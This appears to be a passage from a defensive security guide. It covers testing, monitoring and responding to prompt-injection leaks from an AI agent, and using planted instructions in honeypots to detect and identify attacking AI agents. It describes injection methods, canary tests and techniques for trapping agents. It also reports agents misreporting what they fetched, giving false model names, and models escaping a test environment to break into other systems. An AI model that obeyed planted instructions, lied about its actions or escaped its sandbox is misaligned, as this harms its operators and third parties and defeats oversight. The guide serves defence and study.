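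In this case, Argus stops the agent from disclosing information by making a connection, but not by including it in the content it sends. Its list of sensitive files covers keys and the environment variables of running programs, but not the host name or operating system version. The operator can add files to the list, but that doesn't help with the usual command for the host name, which gets it from the kernel without opening a file. Even a marked program can contact destinations named in the user's task, which here include the mail server.

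The protection for the IP address also has gaps. If the company tells the agent to open linked invoices, the language model in step 5 may decide that the task needs the attacker's page. The domain-name lookup may still get out, so the company should block lookups too. The fetch tool should run as a separate program, because Argus stops the whole process that makes a forbidden connection.

To protect the host name as well, the company could add a reader like the one in AgentSys. The reader would pass on only an invoice number, an amount and a type of question chosen from a fixed list, none of which can carry a request for network settings. The agent that writes the reply would never see the attacker's paragraph. A supplier whose question isn't on the list would have to wait for the bookkeeper.

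## Test the agent, watch it and respond to a leak

The company can measure how often its agent would leak by attacking a copy of it with harmless instructions. The copy should have the same model, tools and network limits as the real agent, but no real mail or keys. The company can't infer this rate from published results for Argus or AgentSys, because the rate depends on the model, the tools, the wording of the attack and the agent's job.

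### Prepare fake details and a server to catch them

A canary value is a unique fake detail that proves a leak if it appears elsewhere. If the company plants a different value in each place, a leaked value also shows where the agent looked.

| Where to plant it | Example | What the agent did if it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | worker-k7q2 | Looked up the host name |
| Environment variable | A fake key ending in m4x9 | Listed its environment |
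| File in the home folder | A fake password containing t6d3 | Opened the file |
| Old email in the archive | A server called ledger-p8w3 | Searched the mail |

Values made of lower-case letters, digits and hyphens are best, because they survive a domain-name lookup unchanged. They shouldn't contain words such as "test" or "canary", which could reveal to the agent that it is being tested. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and other national agencies, warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

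The company also needs its own server and domain. The server should record every web request in full, including its time, headers and source address. It should also accept email and act as the domain's name server, so that it records DNS lookups. A public request-logging site would be less work, but its operator would also receive the details the agent reveals.

Each trial needs its own unguessable link, because scanners visit every server on the internet and a visit to the front page doesn't show that an agent was there. IP addresses are also a poor way to count agents. In June 2026, *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a test by the marketing site Search Engine World, gave each assistant the address of a different page, and Grok fetched its page from eight IP addresses.

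### Plant instructions in everything the agent reads

For the supplier agent, the company should test at least four places: the body of an email, an attached invoice, the page an invoice links to, and an old message in the archive. The test text in each place should give the agent a plausible reason to open the trial's link and include some system details, but shouldn't ask it to change or delete anything. The company should also keep the test pages off public forums, where other people's agents might read them and send the company their own system details.

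The planted text must not contain the canary values, because an agent that only repeated the text would then appear to have leaked them. Silva, Messias and colleagues followed this rule in the 900 trials reported in *Método Reprodutível para Avaliar a Resiliência de Agentes LLM a Ataques*. They asked three Claude models to summarise a public tender. Its appendix contained instructions to find a fake secret in the user's home folder and copy it into the summary. They wrote ten versions of the appendix and tested each one 30 times per model, with a new temporary home folder every time.

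Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked the secret in every run when the appendix called it a record of the document's origin, but in only 3% of runs when the appendix called it a seal of integrity. A company that tested only the seal wording would have thought Haiku fairly safe.

No model leaked anything in the 270 runs where the appendix gave the wrong location for the file or none at all. A test with a vague instruction can therefore make an agent look safer than it is. The host name may be easier to get than a file, since the agent needs only a standard command to find it.

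Attackers can also tailor their wording to a particular model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on a 2024 version of Claude. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The company should keep a fixed set of attack texts to compare results after each change of model or harness, and also have someone try to beat the current agent with new ones.

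### Judge by the network records

An agent's own account of what it did is not evidence. In Search Engine World's test, Perplexity fetched the test page twice and both times told the user it couldn't retrieve the page. Its suggested follow-up questions then quoted the page.

Silva and colleagues used the agent's reply to judge whether it had leaked information. This was reasonable because their agent had no outside connection, so information could leave only through the reply. The supplier agent can also send information out in several other ways.

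For each trial, the company should record separately whether the agent:

- read the planted text
- tried to connect to the test server
- reached the test server
- sent a canary value

A test needs to check whether the agent read the injected text, because an agent that never saw it hasn't resisted it. Only nine of the 12 assistants in Search Engine World's test fetched the page. Mistral was the only one that obeyed the hidden instruction, so the failure rate was one in nine rather than one in 12.

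If the proxy blocks the test domain, attempts to reach it will appear only in the proxy's log. The company should run the test once with the domain blocked, to measure the whole system, and again with it permitted. The second run measures what the model would do if an attacker had an account on a permitted site.

The company also has to run clean trials, with the same emails and links but no planted instruction. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used paired runs like these, changing only the content under test, to study how outside content steers an agent's recommendations. They repeated a run after a technical fault, but never because they disliked the result.

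Suppose the supplier agent's test, with the domain permitted, produced these invented results:

| | Clean emails | Emails with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the email | 60 | 60 |
| Agent opened the link | 57 | 59 |
| A canary value arrived | 0 | 3 |

The planted instruction hardly affected the connections, because the agent opens almost every link anyway. But the agent leaked the canary values only when instructed to send them.

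In tests that use email, the test server may get a visit before the agent has read anything, because some spam filters open links to inspect them. To check whether the agent caused a visit, the company can look for a matching tool call in the harness log, or send the same email to a mailbox that no agent reads and see whether the server still gets a visit.

### What a clean result proves

If an agent leaks with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 5%, 60 trials would all be clean about 4.6% of the time, so 60 clean trials rule out rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The exact upper limit on the leak rate after *n* clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and 3/*n* is a good approximation when *n* is above about 30.

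| Trials, all without a leak | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the company spreads 60 trials evenly over four kinds of content, each kind gets only 15. The company could then say the average rate is probably below 5%, but the rate for attached invoices alone could be as high as 18%. CAISI recommends reporting results for each type of attack as well as the average, partly because some successful attacks do far more damage than others.

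In the invented results above, three leaks in 60 trials give a measured rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 14%.

These limits are easy to get wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in Silva and colleagues' 300 trials, which they report as a rate of at most 1.3%, using a slightly more cautious formula. But Opus opened the secret file in only 22 of those trials. Silva and colleagues give the same 1.3% limit for these 22, although zero leaks in 22 trials is consistent with a rate as high as about 13%. So the evidence that Opus would keep the secret after reading it is weak. The attacks may also have been a poor test of Opus, because Opus 4.8 wrote them.

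A low leak rate per exposure can still mean frequent leaks. An agent that checks a feed every 30 minutes does so 48 times a day. If it finds a planted instruction each time and leaks in 0.5% of cases, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁴⁸, or about 21%, in a day and about 81% in a week. Sixty trials without a leak don't rule out a rate of 4.9%, at which the agent would leak on about 91% of days.

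To keep the daily chance of a leak below 1%, the rate per exposure would have to be about 0.02%. The company would need roughly 14,300 trials without a leak to show that, which is much more work than blocking the connection.

These calculations assume that exposures are independent, with each having the same chance of causing a leak whatever happened before, which is rarely quite true. If the feed shows the same post all day, an agent that ignored it in the morning will probably ignore it in the afternoon, so the daily risk is lower than 21%. An attacker who rewrites the post after each failure can raise the daily risk above 21%.

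CAISI's results show that this assumption can be far off. When it attempted each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, all five attacks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some attacks were much harder than others, and repeating those helped less.

### What to log

| Record | Where it comes from | What it is for |
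|---|---|---|
| Each tool call with its full arguments | Harness | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| The content the agent read just before | Harness | Contains the planted instruction, if there was one |
| Each destination, with time and amount of data | Proxy | Shows what connected, including programs the agent started |
| Each domain-name lookup | Resolver | Reveals data hidden in names |
| Each message sent | Mail service | Shows exactly what left by email |

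The content the agent read is what operators most often leave out of their logs. Without it, an investigator can see that the agent looked up its host name but not why. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output.

The logs belong outside the container, where the agent can't write to them. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of an agent with broad permissions that follows a request to install a security update and delete the firewall's logs.

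Full logs contain suppliers' emails and perhaps passwords. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, notes that storing prompts can raise privacy concerns. The company could delete the text after a few months and keep the list of destinations for longer. Having another AI agent summarise the logs is also risky, because that agent would read the planted instruction too.

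### Which patterns deserve an alert

| Pattern | What it may mean | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A canary value in outgoing data | A leak | Almost none outside tests |
| A request to the metadata service | An attempt to get cloud keys | Few, if nothing on the server uses it |
| A system query, then a new destination or an outside message | Disclosure by content | Many for coding agents, few for the supplier agent |
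| Several blocked connections or failed tool calls after one email | An attacker refining an instruction | Some, from broken links |
| A connection in the proxy's log with no matching tool call | A downloaded program working by itself | Some, from automatic updates |
| One unexplained visit to an unknown site | A trial run by an attacker | Many |

The supplier agent has no reason to look up its host name, so the company can alert on the lookup alone. Programmers' agents look up their host names constantly, so their operators should alert only when an agent both does this and contacts a new destination.

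Canary values work in the real agent as well as in the test copy. Since they have no legitimate use, the harness can block a message that contains one and pause the agent without waiting for a person. Similarly, OWASP suggests automatically blocking any response with text that looks like a password or key, and replacing the credentials.

Even a single visit to an unknown site can be worth investigating. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same planted text on many websites. The text seemed to be a test, possibly to identify vulnerable AI systems before a more serious attack. A daily list of visits to unknown sites, with the text that preceded each one, would probably be enough for an investigation.

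Operators will have to write most of these rules themselves. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that several organisations told NIST, the US standards agency, that standards for logging agents' activity are underdeveloped. NIST is preparing security controls for agents, but its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) listed them last of five planned publications and gave 2027 as the expected completion date for the series.

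### Leaks spread over several requests

A filter that inspects one request at a time can't detect a name that the agent spells out by opening one page per character. If the agent sends worker-k7q2 this way, none of the 11 requests contains the full name.

The company can detect this by grouping requests by task and destination. An agent answering an invoice email normally opens one or two pages on a billing site, so an alert could go off when it opens more than five different pages on a site it has never used. A similar limit would work for lookups of different names under one domain. A program can also join the varying parts of the requests in order and search the result for canary values, including reversed and encoded versions.

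An attacker can stay under such a limit by sending four emails over a month, each with links to a different domain. Grouping by sender would catch this only if the emails came from the same address. The agent can also leak a yes-or-no answer in a single visit, which leaves no pattern to detect. Restricting where the agent can connect is more reliable here than relying on alerts.

Testing has an advantage over monitoring because the company can change the secret. It can run half the trials with the host name worker-k7q2 and half with another name. If the agent opens different pages depending on the name, it is leaking the name, even if no request contains it.

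### Respond in order

The company should write its response plan before a leak happens. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues observe in *When the Playbook Breaks* that very few security teams have a documented plan for a successful prompt injection against an assistant in use. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample plan for prompt injection. According to Zenity's *AI Incident Response*, NIST's current general advice is in SP 800-61 Rev. 3.

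For the supplier agent, the steps would be:

1. Stop the agent. Pause the harness, cancel any scheduled runs and cut the container's network connection, because a program the agent downloaded may still be running. Save a copy of the container and its logs before deleting or restarting anything.
2. Establish what left. Find the first suspicious tool call, the text that preceded it and everything that went out afterwards. If the logs have gaps, assume that the attacker has every detail the agent could read.
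3. Replace credentials if the agent could read any. Create the new ones on a different machine and cancel the old ones.
4. Close exposed services. Scan the server's address from outside, turn off anything that doesn't need to be reachable, and install updates for any software whose version leaked.
5. Change the address where that helps.
6. Remove the planted text from the mailbox, the agent's memory, its saved files and any stored copies of web pages. Then rebuild the container from a clean image.
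7. Report the incident.

The company should start step 3 without waiting for step 2 to end. Thieves can try a stolen key within seconds, so the company should replace a key as soon as the logs show that the agent opened the file containing it, even if there is no sign that the key leaked. For temporary keys from the metadata service, an administrator should revoke the role's active sessions.

A new address helps a home user when an attacker is flooding their connection, or a server owner who meant to keep the old address secret. It does little for billing-prod-02, which scanners will find again within days. Changing the address before step 6 is also pointless, because the agent may open the same link again and reveal the new address.

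Memory is the easiest place to overlook. Some agents save notes for later sessions. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes how text planted in an agent's memory can trigger harmful behaviour across sessions or in other agents. If the supplier agent has saved a note that IT wants the server's name in every reply, deleting the email won't stop the leak. Before restarting the agent, the company should add the attacker's text to its test set, replace the attacker's address with that of its own server, and run the trials again.

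### Who has to know

The IT staff need to know about any leak, and the harness's developer should be told if a flaw in the product contributed. OWASP recommends sharing findings, without identifying details, with bodies such as MITRE. OWASP also suggests scoring each kind of harm from 1 to 4 and using the highest score to decide how urgent an incident is. A leak that barely disrupts the agent but exposes customers' data is therefore critical.

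If the leak included personal data, the company may also have legal duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A company that handles data on a customer's behalf must inform that customer of a breach without undue delay.

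The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which rule applies. Under the 2016 text, the company can send the authority the details in stages, and it shouldn't wait until it has finished investigating to make the first report.

Leaking only 203.0.113.25 and billing-prod-02 would not normally require notification. An employee's home IP address can be personal data, but leaking the address alone often poses little risk. If the agent also sent the attacker part of the mail archive, the company would have to find out whose messages were in it and what they contained.

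## Using the same method to identify attacking agents

An AI agent that breaks into computers reads whatever those computers send back, so defenders can plant instructions for it too. If an intruder obeys text that only a language model would follow, the defender learns that it is an AI. The intruder may also reveal its instructions, its model or something about where it came from. Some website owners already use a milder version of this method to find out whether a visitor is an AI.

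Defenders usually plant the instructions in a honeypot, a decoy system. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that honeypots cause almost no false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to one.

### The first honeypots for AI agents

Three groups published the idea of planting instructions for attacking agents in late 2024. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024) showed that planted instructions could disrupt these agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) used such instructions to look for attacking agents on the internet.

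Reworr and Volkov ran a decoy server that accepted remote logins at ten IP addresses in various countries. They added instructions to the login greeting, some files and the output of common commands, such as the one that identifies the operating system.

The instruction was to run a harmless, made-up command. If the intruder ran it, the server sent a request for the intruder's original instructions. Ordinary attack programs can't understand such a request, but a curious person could, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response time. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

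The table shows how the counts grew. The first row comes from the team's early account, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, and the third from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the latest figures.

| Date | Attempts logged | Suspected agents | Suspects that also passed the speed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three months | 7,584,034 | 8 | 1 |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not stated |
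| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The dashboard lists 14 attempts from only seven addresses, two of them almost identical, so some attempts may be repeat visits. One suspect took more than ten seconds between commands and may have been a person who knowingly followed the injected instructions.

The honeypot also misses any agent that ignores the planted instruction, because it looks like an ordinary attack program. The count could therefore stay at 14 either because few agents attacked or because newer models resist injections better. Attackers who choose their targets carefully may never come across a random decoy.

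### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system designed to stop attacking agents as well as detect them. Mantis runs decoy services beside a server's real ones, such as a file server that anyone can enter and a login page with an obvious flaw. It sends the injected instruction only after a visitor has exploited a decoy, so honest visitors are unlikely to receive it. Formatting codes hide the instruction from people.

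In its passive mode, Mantis sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders. Each listing can contain thousands of folder names, and the attacker pays for the model to read them. In its active mode, Mantis gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine the agent runs on.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three attacking agents on three practice machines, with ten runs for each combination. Without Mantis, the agents broke in six to ten times out of ten. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95%. The machines were easy to break into, which made the test harder for Mantis because an agent could quickly find the real flaw. Most of Mantis's failures occurred when an agent couldn't exploit the fake login page and moved on to a real service.

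These results are for 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pasquini and colleagues expected attackers to adapt, for example by telling their agents to avoid known decoys or running them on isolated machines.

### Decoys that require identification

In November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues tested a well-known injection on five newer models (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026). The injection was a fake user message asking the agent to report its model and harness to an address on the decoy server.

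None of the 30 runs produced a true model name. The agents contacted the address 27 times, but sent empty messages, placeholders or the false name that some versions of the injection had suggested. This contact still revealed that they were AI agents, but the injection also warned the attacker. Every agent recognised the injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could judge fairly, the agent called the server a trap. One recommended in its report that its operator flag the trap for other agents.

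The researchers' alternative makes informative behaviour a condition of access. They call it a shibboleth trap, after a biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced the word. One decoy appears to hold the keys to the computer systems of electricity substations:

1. The agent tries to open a session, and the service refuses until the agent names its model.
2. The agent often gives a false name first, usually that of a retired model. The service rejects common false names and asks again. It never gives an example of a valid answer, because agents copy examples.
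3. The service asks for documents that an engineer might have to write, such as a log entry and a risk assessment.
4. When the agent has written them, the service releases the decoy keys.

With this service, 14 of 15 runs revealed the true model. None of the agents treated the question as hostile during the attack, probably because it looked like a normal part of connecting.

The defender takes the first name the agent gives that isn't on the list of false ones. Across three decoys, this identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when the defender took the first name of any kind. If an agent gives no usable name, a program compares short letter sequences in its writing with those in samples from known models.

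On the two decoys that collected writing, the combined method identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. It did about as well when the agent used a harness or had a task that the writing samples didn't cover. Most of the accuracy came from the names, since writing style alone identified the model in only 36% to 54% of runs. The 15 included few of the best closed models because most of them refused to carry out the attacks.

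### How a harness gives itself away

Another decoy identifies the harness without requesting information from the agent. Some harnesses hide part of a password or key before the model reads it, so the decoy leaks three credentials in different formats and records which one the agent uses.

| Leaked credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
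| Two-part token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

If the agent tries to log in with a shortened credential, the defender can tell which harness shortened it. OpenCode and Claude Code both show all three credentials in full, so this check can't tell them apart. The decoy therefore also delays its answer to one request by 150 seconds and records when the harness times out. It also checks whether the harness runs several tool calls at once or one after another. Together, these checks correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. Most of the failures were in short sessions that gave the decoy too little data.

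These methods would also work on honest agents. A supplier's billing site could refuse to show an invoice until the agent on billing-prod-02 named its model. An allowlist wouldn't prevent this, because the site would be on it. Hiding keys from the model is still worthwhile, even if it helps a site recognise the harness.

### Agents told to hide their identity

Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give a false name whenever asked what they were. The agents gave it in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and so did that of the combined method, which trusts a declared name if there is one. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

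The researchers suggest accepting a declared name only if the defender has writing samples from that model. This check raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models outside the set of 15. An attacker who chose a name from the set would pass the check, so a defender who suspects the name is false should rely on the writing alone.

The 77% figure may also be too high. All of these runs had the same task, and identification by writing style was much less accurate in the main tests. An attacker could also have a second model rewrite the text to disguise its style, which the researchers didn't test.

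Attackers can also train or instruct their agents to avoid decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth*, an agent called Rouxii identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and 19% without the list. The researchers therefore built a system of AI agents that designs and tests new traps. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one by a DeepSeek model and harness that were not in the tests.

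### Where logging ends and hacking back begins

Lawfare describes a traditional hack back as a victim breaking into the attacker's systems, but notes that the term now also covers defences inside the victim's own network. The legal risk depends largely on whose computer the defender affects. The table gives a rough guide for a private company in the United States.

| What the defender does | Whose machine it affects | Legal risk |
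|---|---|---|
| Records the address of a visitor | The defender's | Low, as this is ordinary logging |
| Requires a model name before giving access | The defender's | Probably low |
| Plants an instruction to send back the host name | The visitor's | Unclear |
| Plants a file that reports where someone opens it | The visitor's | Unclear |
| Makes the agent give the defender control of its machine | The visitor's | High, as this is hacking back |

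In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the lawyer John Carlin says files that report their location fall in a "grayer area". Using such a file to cause damage would look more like hacking back. An instruction to send back a host name seems similar to a file that reports its location, because both collect information from someone else's computer without permission.

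The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that the law fits injections poorly because it was written for people who deliberately access a system. A defender would be unwise to rely on the argument that the attacker's own agent chose to run the command, because the defender wrote the instruction to get that result.

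There is a reasonable case for letting victims do more. *Delegating Hacking Back* argues that companies hit by ransomware can do little except pay, report the crime to overburdened agencies or close down. Taking over an attacking machine could also protect the attacker's other targets. Mantis responds only to visitors who have already broken into a decoy, which reduces the risk of hitting innocent ones.

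The argument against using this method on attackers is that the machine may belong to someone else. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* warns of damage to uninvolved systems and a cycle of retaliation. It says the prevailing view is that US law bans all private hacking back. *Say Shibboleth* also concludes that such methods are "not generally applicable", although its lead author, Pasquini, helped create Mantis.

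The US government has since made a narrow exception. In August 2026, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) set up a programme that lets vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. Officials must approve each operation in writing, and a company that hits an American system by mistake must stop and report it.

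The law firm Cooley (2026) warns in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* that participants could still face lawsuits in the United States and prosecution abroad. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports concerns about escalation and blaming the wrong attacker. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that in mid-October the government was still choosing the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. The programme does not allow an ordinary company to turn on Mantis's active mode.

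### What an address proves about an attacker

An address in a honeypot's log proves that a machine using that address connected at a certain time, but not who controlled the machine.

| Where the connection came from | Whom the address leads to |
|---|---|
| A rented server | The hosting company, which may know its customer |
| An anonymity network such as Tor | A volunteer who relays other people's traffic |
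| A hacked computer | Another victim |
| A hijacked AI agent | The company that runs the agent |
| An AI company's test | The AI company or its cloud provider |

daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* describes a honeypot that recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes from what seemed to be an AI agent. They all came through one Tor exit node, the last relay before the target, so the address revealed nothing about where the agent was running.

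Hijacked agents make the problem worse. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) shows that a malicious web server can take over an agent built for security testing. If someone hijacked the agent on the invoice server and used it to attack another company, that company's log would show billing-prod-02's address, 203.0.113.25. A defender who hacked back would damage the invoice server and do little harm to the attacker.

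The attacker may be an AI company's own model rather than a criminal. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face without direct human instruction. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained access to three organisations' systems during security tests. An IP address obtained from such an attack could lead to the AI company, which would need to know about the attack immediately.

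Knowing the model and harness doesn't identify the attacker either, because thousands of people may use the same combination. But if the model runs only on its developer's servers, the defender can ask the developer, who may be able to use its records to match the time of the attack to an account. With an open model, there may be no such records, because anyone can run it privately.

The address is still useful when a defender passes it to someone with the authority to act. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe how AWS used its own network of honeypots to map the servers controlling a group of hijacked machines. AWS then worked with the hosting company to take the servers down within 48 hours, without breaking into any systems.

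If billing-prod-02 is attacked, the company can send the attacking agent's IP address, the exact time and the relevant logs to the hosting company or the police. It can also block the address temporarily, but shouldn't do so automatically based only on honeypot evidence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers fed the domains of legitimate security companies to research honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those domains.
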